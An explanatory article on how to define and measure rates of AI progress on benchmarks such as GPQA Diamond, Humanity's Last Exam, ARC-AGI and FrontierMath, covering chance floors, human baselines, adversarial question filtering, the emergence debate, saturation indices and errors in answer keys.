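# Defining and measuring rates of progress on AI benchmarks

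## What a benchmark score records, and what a rate of progress is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. They run each new system on the same tasks, order the scores by release date and treat how fast the scores rise as the rate of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models and collects results from elsewhere, publishes several such series. One covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, got 35% of the questions right, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, got 87%.

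Epoch's table holds dozens of scores between those two, and most of them did not beat the best earlier score. Dropping these leaves the frontier series, which is the best score achieved so far at each date. At six-month intervals from July 2023 to July 2025, it was 35%, 42%, 54%, 77% and 87%. The series cannot fall by definition, so when GPT-5 scored 85% in August 2025, the frontier stayed at 87%.

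Whether that climb was fast or accelerating depends on what each percentage represents and which of several quantities "rate" refers to.

### From answers to a score

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, which is one question or task. GPQA Diamond has 198 items with four options each. A sample item in *GPQA*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for one version of the test, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. The model has to reply with a letter in a prescribed form. The score is accuracy, or k/N for k right answers out of N items. Each right answer adds about half a percentage point to the score, so the rise from 35% to 87% is roughly 103 more correct answers.

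Some of those answers would be correct by luck. A blind guess among m options succeeds with probability 1/m, and the average of 1/m over all items is the chance floor, the expected score from guessing. On GPQA Diamond it is 25%, which puts Claude 2 only ten points above it. Models can score below the floor. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for an early Mistral model, because both often gave their answers in the wrong form and earned no points for them.

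A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts). For GPQA Diamond, Epoch asks the model to reason step by step, shows it no worked examples, uses the developer's default randomness setting and, for most models, averages 16 runs. The announced score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch got 55%, give or take 3. That gap is as large as Claude 2's lead over guessing. Epoch attributes it to differences in settings but could not tell which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the randomness setting.

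A human baseline is the score that people reach on the same items under stated conditions. GPQA has several. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual two for the full set of 448 questions: 65% for experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field, and 34% for skilled non-experts who spent over half an hour per question, on average, with web access. Neither number applies to the Diamond subset, which keeps only questions that both expert annotators got right and most non-experts got wrong, because this selection changes how people score. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a widely used overview of test results, nevertheless applies the 65% figure to the 198 Diamond questions.

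For *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond set. They scored just under 70%, according to the press report in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. A third figure, 81.2% for expert validators, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as reported by the trade magazine R&D World. If those validators' right answers decided which questions stayed in the set, this figure is biased upward. On Epoch's series, the frontier passed both 65% and 70% with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 81.2% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The choice of experts changes the date of "expert level" by only about three months, because the frontier was rising steeply at the time.

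### The tests

GPQA Diamond is an easy case because every item has the same format and the same chance of being guessed correctly. The other commonly used tests are less uniform.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to Biblical Hebrew. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers later published the test in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with five or more options, and the rest need an exact short answer, which another AI model checks against the answer key. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions can earn at most about 5% of the total score (0.24 × 20%). The organisers admitted only questions that leading models of the day failed (with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple choice),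 so the first scores were low partly by design. The organisers estimate that expert reviewers dispute 15.4% of the public set. They give no human score, and it is unclear who should take the exam to provide one because it covers so many specialisms.

The ARC-AGI tests, by contrast, require almost no knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. With ten colours, even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways, so blind guessing scores essentially zero. Yet in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) disregard scores below 5% on the second test, because crude shortcuts that happen to fit a puzzle can produce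 them, which puts the test's practical floor above zero.

Human scores on these puzzles also need careful reading. The scores of 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 come from only two people. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public, who succeeded in 75% of their attempts, averaged by task. The same paper describes the tasks as 100% solvable by humans, which means only that at least two testers solved each task.

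ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of possible actions and must work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores each completed level by comparing action counts:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

Here a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number a fairly good human needed (the upper-median performer among whichever of ten testers finished the level). Later levels count for more, and the total for a game is capped at the weighted share of levels completed. A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25% for the level. A total of 25% can therefore come from a system that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human, or from one that finishes only some levels but does so efficiently. On GPQA Diamond, guessing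 also scores 25%. Random play rarely solves a level in ARC-AGI-3. The designers aimed for levels that it solves no more than once in 10,000 tries, though it solves one introductory level once in 355.

Harnesses can make a large difference here. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that harness. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as evidence that scores achieved with such harnesses partly reflect human insight about particular games. For its official leaderboard at the launch in March 2026, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

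FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own test of original mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and the fourth is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current version, which dates from June 2026 and has 338 problems, 43 of them in the fourth tier. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems in the earlier version. The model may run Python code, within a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and submits a short program that returns its answer. A script checks the result against the known solution and awards one point or none. Because the answers are exact numbers or symbolic expressions, guessing would score close to zero.

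*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that Epoch held at MIT to get a human baseline for the benchmark. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and about 35% were solved by at least one team. The lower figure is probably too low, because no team had a specialist in every field, while the higher one in effect allows eight attempts at each problem. Reweighting the results to match the difficulty of the whole benchmark gave about 30% and 52%. Like the article, I would not rely on this rough adjustment, because the same reweighting implies 37% for the model o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark.

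| Test | One item | Score from guessing | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science question with four options | 25% | Just under 70% (OpenAI's experts); 65% and 81.2% also in circulation |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic question, mostly with an exact short answer | At most about 5% | None given |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzle | Near 0% | 97% and 98% (two people) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzle with combined rules | Near 0% | 75% of attempts, averaged by task |
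| ARC-AGI-3 | Game without instructions | Near 0% | 100% for a player who matches the human action count on every level |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics problem with a checkable answer | Near 0% | 19% (average team) or 35% (any team), on 23 problems |

Labels such as "science" and "reasoning" are less precise than the table might suggest. Stanford HAI lists GPQA under general reasoning, with ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, and lists FrontierMath under mathematics.

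### Three quantities with one name

Write F(t) for the frontier score at date t. The most familiar rate is the gain per year:

g = [F(t₂) − F(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

From Claude 2 to Grok 4 the gain is 52 points in almost exactly two years, or 26 points a year.

Other people mean the time the frontier took to get from one chosen score to another. On GPQA Diamond, the frontier first reached 40% with GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, 60% with o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and 80% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. The first 20-point rise took 311 days and the second took 165. At a steady 26 points a year, each would have taken about 281 days. The two measures are interchangeable only if scores rise at a constant rate, which they did not do here.

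Threshold times also depend on when models are released, because the frontier rises in jumps. It went from 62% to 77% with o1, so the measured time from 65% to 75% was zero. Rounding can also change threshold times, since Epoch's table gives whole percentages. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet actually scored 79.6%, then Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach 80%, 29 days later.

The third quantity is the change in the rate itself, which is what claims of acceleration or slowdown describe. The frontier rose 19 points in the first year of the series and 33 in the second, so the yearly gain grew by 14 points and progress accelerated. The half-year gains were 7, 12, 23 and then 10 points. The rate rose over the first three half-years and then fell by more than half, but 10 points in half a year is still a pace of 20 points a year, so progress can be fast without accelerating. Epoch wrote of its benchmark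 trends overall that growth showed "no sign of slowing down". Progress on this series, measured in points, had slowed by July 2025. That need not contradict Epoch, since the other tests had more room left above the best scores.

### What has to be settled first

Even the plain figure of 26 points a year rests on five decisions:

- The start. The clock could begin with Claude 2's 35%, with GPT-4's 31% a month earlier, or with the first score that counts as real ability on the test.
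- The end. It could stop at the latest record or at saturation, the point near the top where the test no longer separates the best systems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".
- The unit. Percentage points are one option; log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, are another.
- The admitted scores. An analyst may accept only Epoch's runs or also developers' own figures, and has to choose among harnesses and versions of the test.
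- The fitted curve. The 26 points come from a straight line through two scores. A line or an S-shaped curve through all the frontier scores would generally give a different rate.

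## Choosing the starting point: first competent performance

The natural starting point for measuring progress is the first competent performance, meaning the first score that reflects real ability on the test. The main ways to define that score are the best score on the day the benchmark was released, the first score that guessing cannot explain, a fixed share of the range between chance and a perfect score, and the score of human non-experts.

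### Four possible starts

Publication is the easiest start to date. Contextual AI, an AI company, used it in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a set of charts showing how quickly systems caught up with people on well-known benchmarks. It took the best score in each benchmark's own paper as the start and rescaled every later score X as

(X − human score) / |starting score − human score|

Each curve therefore begins at −1 and reaches 0 at human level. The starting score affects a curve's slope but not the date on which it reaches 0. A ten-point gain covers half the distance if the first models were 20 points behind people, and a fifth if they were 50 points behind. Using this starting point assumes that no progress worth counting happened before publication. That is doubtful for GPQA Diamond because, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, GPT-4 scored 39% when the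 test came out, already 14 points above guessing.

A statistical start ignores the publication date. If a model answers all 198 questions at random, luck spreads its scores around the 25% floor with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 198) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. A one-sided 5% test, which a pure guesser passes one time in twenty, sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors higher, at about 30%. An exact count gives 61 right answers, or 30.8%. In Epoch AI's table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only just clears this with 31%.

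This starting point counts any detectable ability as competence, and what is detectable depends on the size of the test. On all 448 GPQA questions, for example, the threshold would be 28.4%. Where guessing scores zero, a single right answer meets the threshold, which is too lenient for a test such as Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* warns that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

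Even on GPQA Diamond, 30% is not always the right threshold, because most of Epoch's scores are averages of 16 runs. If a model guessed at random on every question in each run, the standard error of the average would be 0.8 points, and the threshold would be 26.3%. The extra runs don't reduce the standard error for a model that repeats its answers, so its threshold stays at 30%.

A tendency to pick the same letter can also lift a model's score above the floor. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options of legal multiple-choice questions without the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, because it answered A on 92% of the items and A was correct on 29% of them.

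The threshold should also account for the number of models tested. If twenty models all guess, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level, and a frontier series would select that one. Keeping the chance of any false pass at 5% across all twenty raises the threshold to about 34%. Claude 2 passes this threshold with 35%, but GPT-4 misses it.

A simpler option is to set the threshold at a fixed share of the range from guessing to a perfect score. On GPQA Diamond, a tenth of that range gives a threshold of 25 + 0.1 × 75 = 32.5%, and Claude 2 was the first model to exceed it, in July 2023. This threshold does not depend on the number of questions, and it carries over to other tests once scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and the ceiling as 1. Using the same share for every test assumes that a tenth of one test represents about as much ability as a tenth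 of another. The choice of a tenth is also arbitrary, and a fifth would move the starting point to GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Claude 2's score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it could have passed the threshold by luck.

Parity with non-experts is easier to explain to a general audience, but it requires a human score on the same items. GPQA Diamond has no such score for non-experts. Given how its questions were selected, non-experts would probably score below the 34% they reached on the full set, and perhaps no better than guessing, in which case any model scoring above chance has already passed them. ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite problem, because the public scored 75% and measurement would start only after most of the progress had been made. Humanity's Last Exam has no human score, so this starting point can't be used for it.

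On GPQA Diamond, the choice between the statistical start and a tenth of the range hardly matters. Starting from GPT-4 instead of Claude 2 raises the average gain up to Grok 4 only from 26 to 27 points a year. The choice matters more on FrontierMath. In Epoch's 2025 results, the first non-zero score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1% in June 2024, and the first score above a tenth of the range was o3-mini's 11% in January 2025. The average gain up to GPT-5's 25% in August 2025 is 21 points a year from the first of these starts and 27 from the second. That difference is large enough to change which of two benchmarks appears to show faster progress.

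### Ability that predates the test

GPT-4 already scored 39% when GPQA was released, so the record begins too late to show the start of the rise, a problem called censoring. It is common because builders usually publish a test after models can already do some of it. Running older models on the new test fixes this, and models trained before the test was published cannot have learned the answers from it.

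Epoch's table covers part of the missing stretch. Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, scored 26%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27% and 28%. Those two versions date from November 2023 and January 2024, so they only roughly represent what earlier models could do. The oldest model in the table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, already scored above the 30% threshold, so the statistical start is June 2023 or earlier.

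One practical problem with this remedy is that developers withdraw old models. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) tried to build a fresh copy of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but could not copy the part that the test's creators had filtered with a version of GPT-3, because that version was no longer available.

Scores from different periods also come from different set-ups. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark was released and 31% in Epoch's later run, perhaps because the prompts or the versions of GPT-4 differed. Combining the two records would introduce an eight-point change unrelated to progress.

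### Questions chosen because models failed them

Builders of hard tests often try candidate questions on current models and discard the ones the models answer correctly. This lowers the scores at launch, so part of the later gain is just a rebound from an artificially low starting point.

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark's builders start with 1,000 candidate questions and a model that always answers 300 correctly, answers another 200 correctly half the time, and never solves the remaining 500. Its expected score is 40%. The builders run it once and discard the 400 questions it gets right. Of the 600 left, it can answer 100 half the time, so on a second run it gets about 50 right, or 8%. A rival model with the same overall score but different strengths can answer 250 of the discarded questions and 150 of the others. A later model can answer all 400 discarded questions and 300 of the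 others.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 candidates | Score on the 600 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model used as the filter, run again | 40% | 8% |
| Rival of equal ability | 40% | 25% |
| Later, better model | 70% | 50% |

On the published test, the best score rises by 42 points from the filter model to the later one. The rival would have scored 17 points higher than the filter model without being any better overall. On the full set of candidates, the gain from the filter model to the later one is 30 points.

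Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions this way. It tested each question before submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. The best 550 questions earned prizes of $500 or $5,000, which gave contributors a reason to keep trying.

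On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, although the filter should have removed almost every question they could answer. The organisers attribute these scores to the models' inconsistency, since a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time. Edits during review may also have contributed, because the reviewers' instructions mention that models often succeed after someone improves the mathematical notation.

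Comparing o1, one of the filter models, with o3-mini, which was not, gives a rough idea of the rebound. Both reached 77% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's tests, but on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini scored 13.4%. The filter may account for part of that gap, but the models' different strengths could also explain much of it, since o3-mini's advantage was mostly in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and it did slightly worse than o1 in chemistry.

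Other tests give clearer evidence. *Benchmark Inflation* found that two GPT-3 models scored significantly higher on the unfiltered part of TruthfulQA than on the part filtered with GPT-3. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) varied the strength of the filter model. Stronger filters lowered every tested model's score, and the drop could be especially large for a model built on the same pretrained base as the filter. On two of the filtered sets, all models scored between 35% and 45%, close enough that different results on a few questions could change their ranking.

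Removing questions that one model can answer from the options alone also does little to stop a better model from answering the rest that way. The legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* had passed this filter with another model, but GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options alone.

Recent benchmarks still drop questions that current models answer correctly, but their rules differ. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops multiple-choice questions only if both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer them correctly, partly to remove questions that models can answer from memory. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of web-search agents, drops questions that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 answers correctly across several trials. Both rules are milder than a single failure-only filter because they keep some questions that a current model can already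 answer, so they should lower the launch score less. An analyst comparing launch scores across tests needs to know both the filtering rule and the models used to apply it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Even without a filter, a score can stay near zero while the underlying ability improves. Many test questions take several steps to solve but earn a point only for a correct final answer. If a problem has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability p^L. For ten steps:

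- at 50% per step, it solves 0.1% of problems;
- at 80% per step, 11%;
- at 95% per step, 60%.

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and its success rate per step starts at 50% and rises by five points a year. Its score climbs by 11 points in the first six years and by 49 in the next three. If the starting point is set at a tenth of the score range, the model reaches it only when it gets 79% of individual steps right, or 89% for a twenty-step problem.

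The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. The paper plotted scores against training computation. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On TruthfulQA, another of the paper's examples, the GPT-3 models never rose above guessing, while the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher jumped to more than 20% above it. TruthfulQA's builders had filtered its questions against GPT-3, so that contrast reflects the choice of questions as much as scale.

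Wei and colleagues warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. They found that on six tasks, models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers while their scores remained near the floor. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which do not require every part of a long answer to be right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric causes most such jumps. They used the p^L formula with tokens as the steps, and noted that real tokens are not independent. They scored the same GPT-3 outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition in two ways. Exact accuracy jumped on long answers, whereas the number of edits needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. When they added more test problems, even the smallest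 models scored above chance, so some of the apparent zeros came from having too few test problems.

They also found that two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. That share would be weak evidence if most tasks used those metrics. The rescoring is stronger evidence because it applies a different metric to the same outputs.

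In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that users often want exact answers, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use. He added that nobody had shown that a smooth metric could predict when exact answers would start to appear. On some tasks, such as transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the smoother metrics also bent sharply.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two broad multiple-choice exams during training. It compared accuracy with two graded measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right option. All three measures began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level.

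*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition with many different random seeds. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain sudden jumps in performance.

The BIG-Bench count also faces a technical objection. Schaeffer and colleagues partly relied on an emergence score, which divides the total change by the size of a typical step between models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 85 / 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

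More recent evidence weighs against Wei's doubts about prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which probability-based metrics made several benchmarks, including the programming test HumanEval, over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target computation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that continuous metrics can show how robust a particular jump is.

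Applying that check to a benchmark's history requires partial credit or answer probabilities for the older models, but Epoch's table gives only final scores. On a test such as FrontierMath, the starting point based on the table is therefore the date when models began getting complete answers right. The component skills may have been improving for years before that.

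## Choosing the end point: ceiling, plateau and saturation

The average rate of gain on a benchmark also depends on the end point chosen. Measuring past the point where the best models' scores level off lowers the average, while stopping earlier leaves out some of the improvement. Analysts can choose among four end points: a fixed share of the ceiling (the highest score attainable in practice), parity with human experts, the point where scores no longer separate the best models, and the retirement of the test.

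### Four possible ends

The end point can be set at a fixed share of the ceiling, just as the start can. On GPQA Diamond, nine tenths of the way from guessing to a perfect score is 25 + 0.9 × 75 = 92.5%. Stanford HAI reports a best result of 93% for 2025. The best score was still 87% in August, so it must have passed 92.5% in the last months of the year.

Models reached parity with the expert validators' 81.2% earlier, in March 2025 on Epoch AI's series. Stanford HAI dates the crossing to late 2024 because it counts the 87.7% that OpenAI announced for o3. By the end of 2025, the best score was 12 points above the experts'. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the experts are at 75% and the best model of 2025 is at 91%, so measuring progress only up to parity leaves out the top quarter of the scale.

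The choice of end point changes the measured rate. From Claude 2's 35% in July 2023 to parity in March 2025, the frontier gained 46 points, or 27 points a year. From the same start to 93% at the end of 2025, it gained 58 points, or 23 a year. Extending the period by another year with no further gain would lower the average to 17.

Human parity is also a different score on each test. For MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, Stanford HAI uses the best human expert's score, 88.6%, as its reference. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell just short of human level in February 2026 with 88.2%, although it might well have beaten the experts' average score.

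To show many tests on one chart, Stanford HAI divides each year's best score by the human baseline, so 93% on GPQA Diamond becomes 115%. It also reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These also appear to be percentages of the human baseline, since the same chapter lists raw scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. Anyone who took them for raw scores would wrongly conclude that models had reached the top of the test.

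The date a benchmark is retired is easy to identify, but it depends on people's decisions as much as on scores. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding faults in the test. Other tests stay in use after they stop distinguishing the leading models. Many of 2025's leading models have scores on Math-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, even though the top five are within one point of each other. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, defends even a test that models max out on the day of its release, because it puts a number on what had been only an impression of progress. However, such a test can't show how long scores took to rise.

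### Measuring the loss of separation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the loss of separation into a number, the saturation index. It compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the top five scores on the benchmark's leaderboard, from s₁ (the best) down to s₅.
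2. Estimate the noise in the first and fifth scores as SE(s) = √[s(1 − s) / √n], where n is the number of questions.
3. Divide the gap by the combined noise: R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²].
4. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1: S = exp(−R²).

S equals 1 when all five models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The study calls S low or very low below 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. On Math-500, o3 leads with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 comes fifth with 98.2%. The combined noise for 500 questions is 3.4 points, so R = 1.0 / 3.4 ≈ 0.30 and S ≈ 0.92.

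The second step divides by √n, whereas the textbook formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and dividing by n would make the largest appear to have almost no noise. As a result, Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, gets the error bars of a 50-question test. The last column of this table shows the index with n in place of √n.

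| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Noise with √n (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

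The GPQA Diamond row uses the study's five scores but the correct number of questions. The study's data list 564 questions, which would give an index of 0.80.

Under the textbook formula, only LiveBench, a regularly refreshed collection of questions, stays in the high category. A wider margin of error has some merit, because the choice of questions is not the only source of noise in leaderboard scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, has two GPQA Diamond scores that are ten points apart. But that extra noise comes from test settings, and the √n rule treats it as if it depended on the number of questions.

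The labels also fit poorly with the study's own significance test, which treats the top models as statistically alike if R is at most 1.96. S is only 0.02 at that limit. Humanity's Last Exam has an R of 1.23, so its top five models count as alike, yet the study describes the exam as having strong discriminative power. That description is correct, because the gap is almost nine times the noise when calculated with the textbook formula. For TruthfulQA, the study describes a gap of 6.7 points as exceeding the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is 8.6 points by its own figures.

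### What the 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They searched 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, and added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches. Every benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks, and the analysis covered 14 properties related to saturation, such as age, size, language and answer format.

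Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. This count depends heavily on the settings. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when the team replaced √n with n, and 48% did when it used the top three models instead of the top five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category, and the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlations of about 0.9). The study therefore supports its ranking of benchmarks by saturation better than its headline claim that nearly half are saturated.

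Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age and size were nevertheless the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean less estimated noise and a lower index. The effect of age could be stronger than it looks, because the requirement for a current leaderboard probably removed old tests that developers had abandoned after solving them. A benchmark's citation count no longer mattered once the analysis accounted for age.

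Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and ARC-AGI was one of several that still separated the leading models when the team collected scores. But the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of expert writing from the effect of age.

The study found no measurable difference in saturation between public and private tests, and it rejects the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so moving one of them between saturated and unsaturated would change the private group's saturated share by 25 points. A sample that small could easily miss a large protective effect. The finding that open-ended tests saturated about as much as multiple-choice and other closed ones is more reliable, because the two groups had 31 and 28 benchmarks and were similar in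 age.

Some of the study's leaderboards also omit recent models, and leaderboards for the same test can use different set-ups. A more basic problem for timing progress is that the index describes a single moment and doesn't show when a test saturated. An analyst would have to recompute it after every release to find that date, and even then the best score might keep rising. GPQA Diamond already had a high index when its best score was 87.7%, and that score then rose another five points.

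### Saturation and stagnation

Models can have similar scores because they are all near the maximum score or because they have all stopped improving at a lower level. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case saturation and the second stagnation. They see signs of stagnation on LiveBench, where the top five scores are close together at about 79%.

Whether a flat stretch counts toward the average rate of progress depends on whether it reflects saturation or stagnation. A saturated test can no longer measure improvement, so the measurement period should end when saturation begins. During stagnation, models could score higher but don't, so the flat stretch is a real slowdown and belongs in the average. Suppose the best score on a test climbs from 20% to 60% in two years, stays there for a year, and then climbs to 90% in the fourth year. The average gain over all four years is 17.5 percentage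 points a year. An analyst who mistook the pause for saturation would stop after two years and report 20 points a year, while one who left out the pause would report about 23.

Scores can stagnate for several reasons, including a weakness that all current models share and a test too noisy to show small gains. Progress may resume when developers find a new approach, as happened when they trained models to reason at length or to use tools.

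The saturation index does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. It has no term for closeness to the ceiling, and the study uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the leading model is at the top by definition. The same gap between scores even gives a slightly higher index near 50% than near the ceiling, because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%. On a 500-question test, a one-point gap gives an index of 0.92 near 99% and more than 0.99 near 50%. The count of 29 therefore includes stagnant tests, such as LiveBench, as well as saturated ones.

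Telling saturation apart from a plateau below the ceiling requires an independent estimate of the ceiling. A curve fitted to the scores can supply an estimate, but the curve flattens in both cases. Checking the answer keys for errors gives more direct evidence.

### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

A model that answers every question correctly still loses points wherever the answer key is wrong. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, the ceiling is 92%. A model that scores 90% has then reached about 98% of the attainable score (90/92) and can gain only two more points.

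This assumes that models never match a wrong key. In general,

score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

where w is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions and m is the share of wrong keys it matches. A model can match one by making the question writer's mistake or by having seen the key in training. If it matched a quarter of them in the example above, a score of 90% would correspond to 95.7% accuracy on the sound questions.

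A high score also limits how many answer keys can be wrong. The 93% on GPQA Diamond means that at most 7% of its keys are wrong, unless the model matched some of the wrong ones. If the true ceiling is 93% rather than 100%, nine tenths of the range falls at 86.2% instead of 92.5%, and Grok 4 had already passed 86.2% in July 2025. Fourteen questions with wrong keys, out of 198, would move the end point several months earlier.

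FrontierMath had far more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The rate was 43% in the first three tiers and 38% in the fourth. A month earlier, Epoch had announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If between a third and 42% of the problems were impossible to score on, the old ceiling was between 58% and 67%, and GPT-5's 25% in August 2025 was about 40% of what was attainable. The ceiling was higher if some of the corrected errors did not affect the answers. The corrected version is in effect a new test, so its scores do not simply continue the old series.

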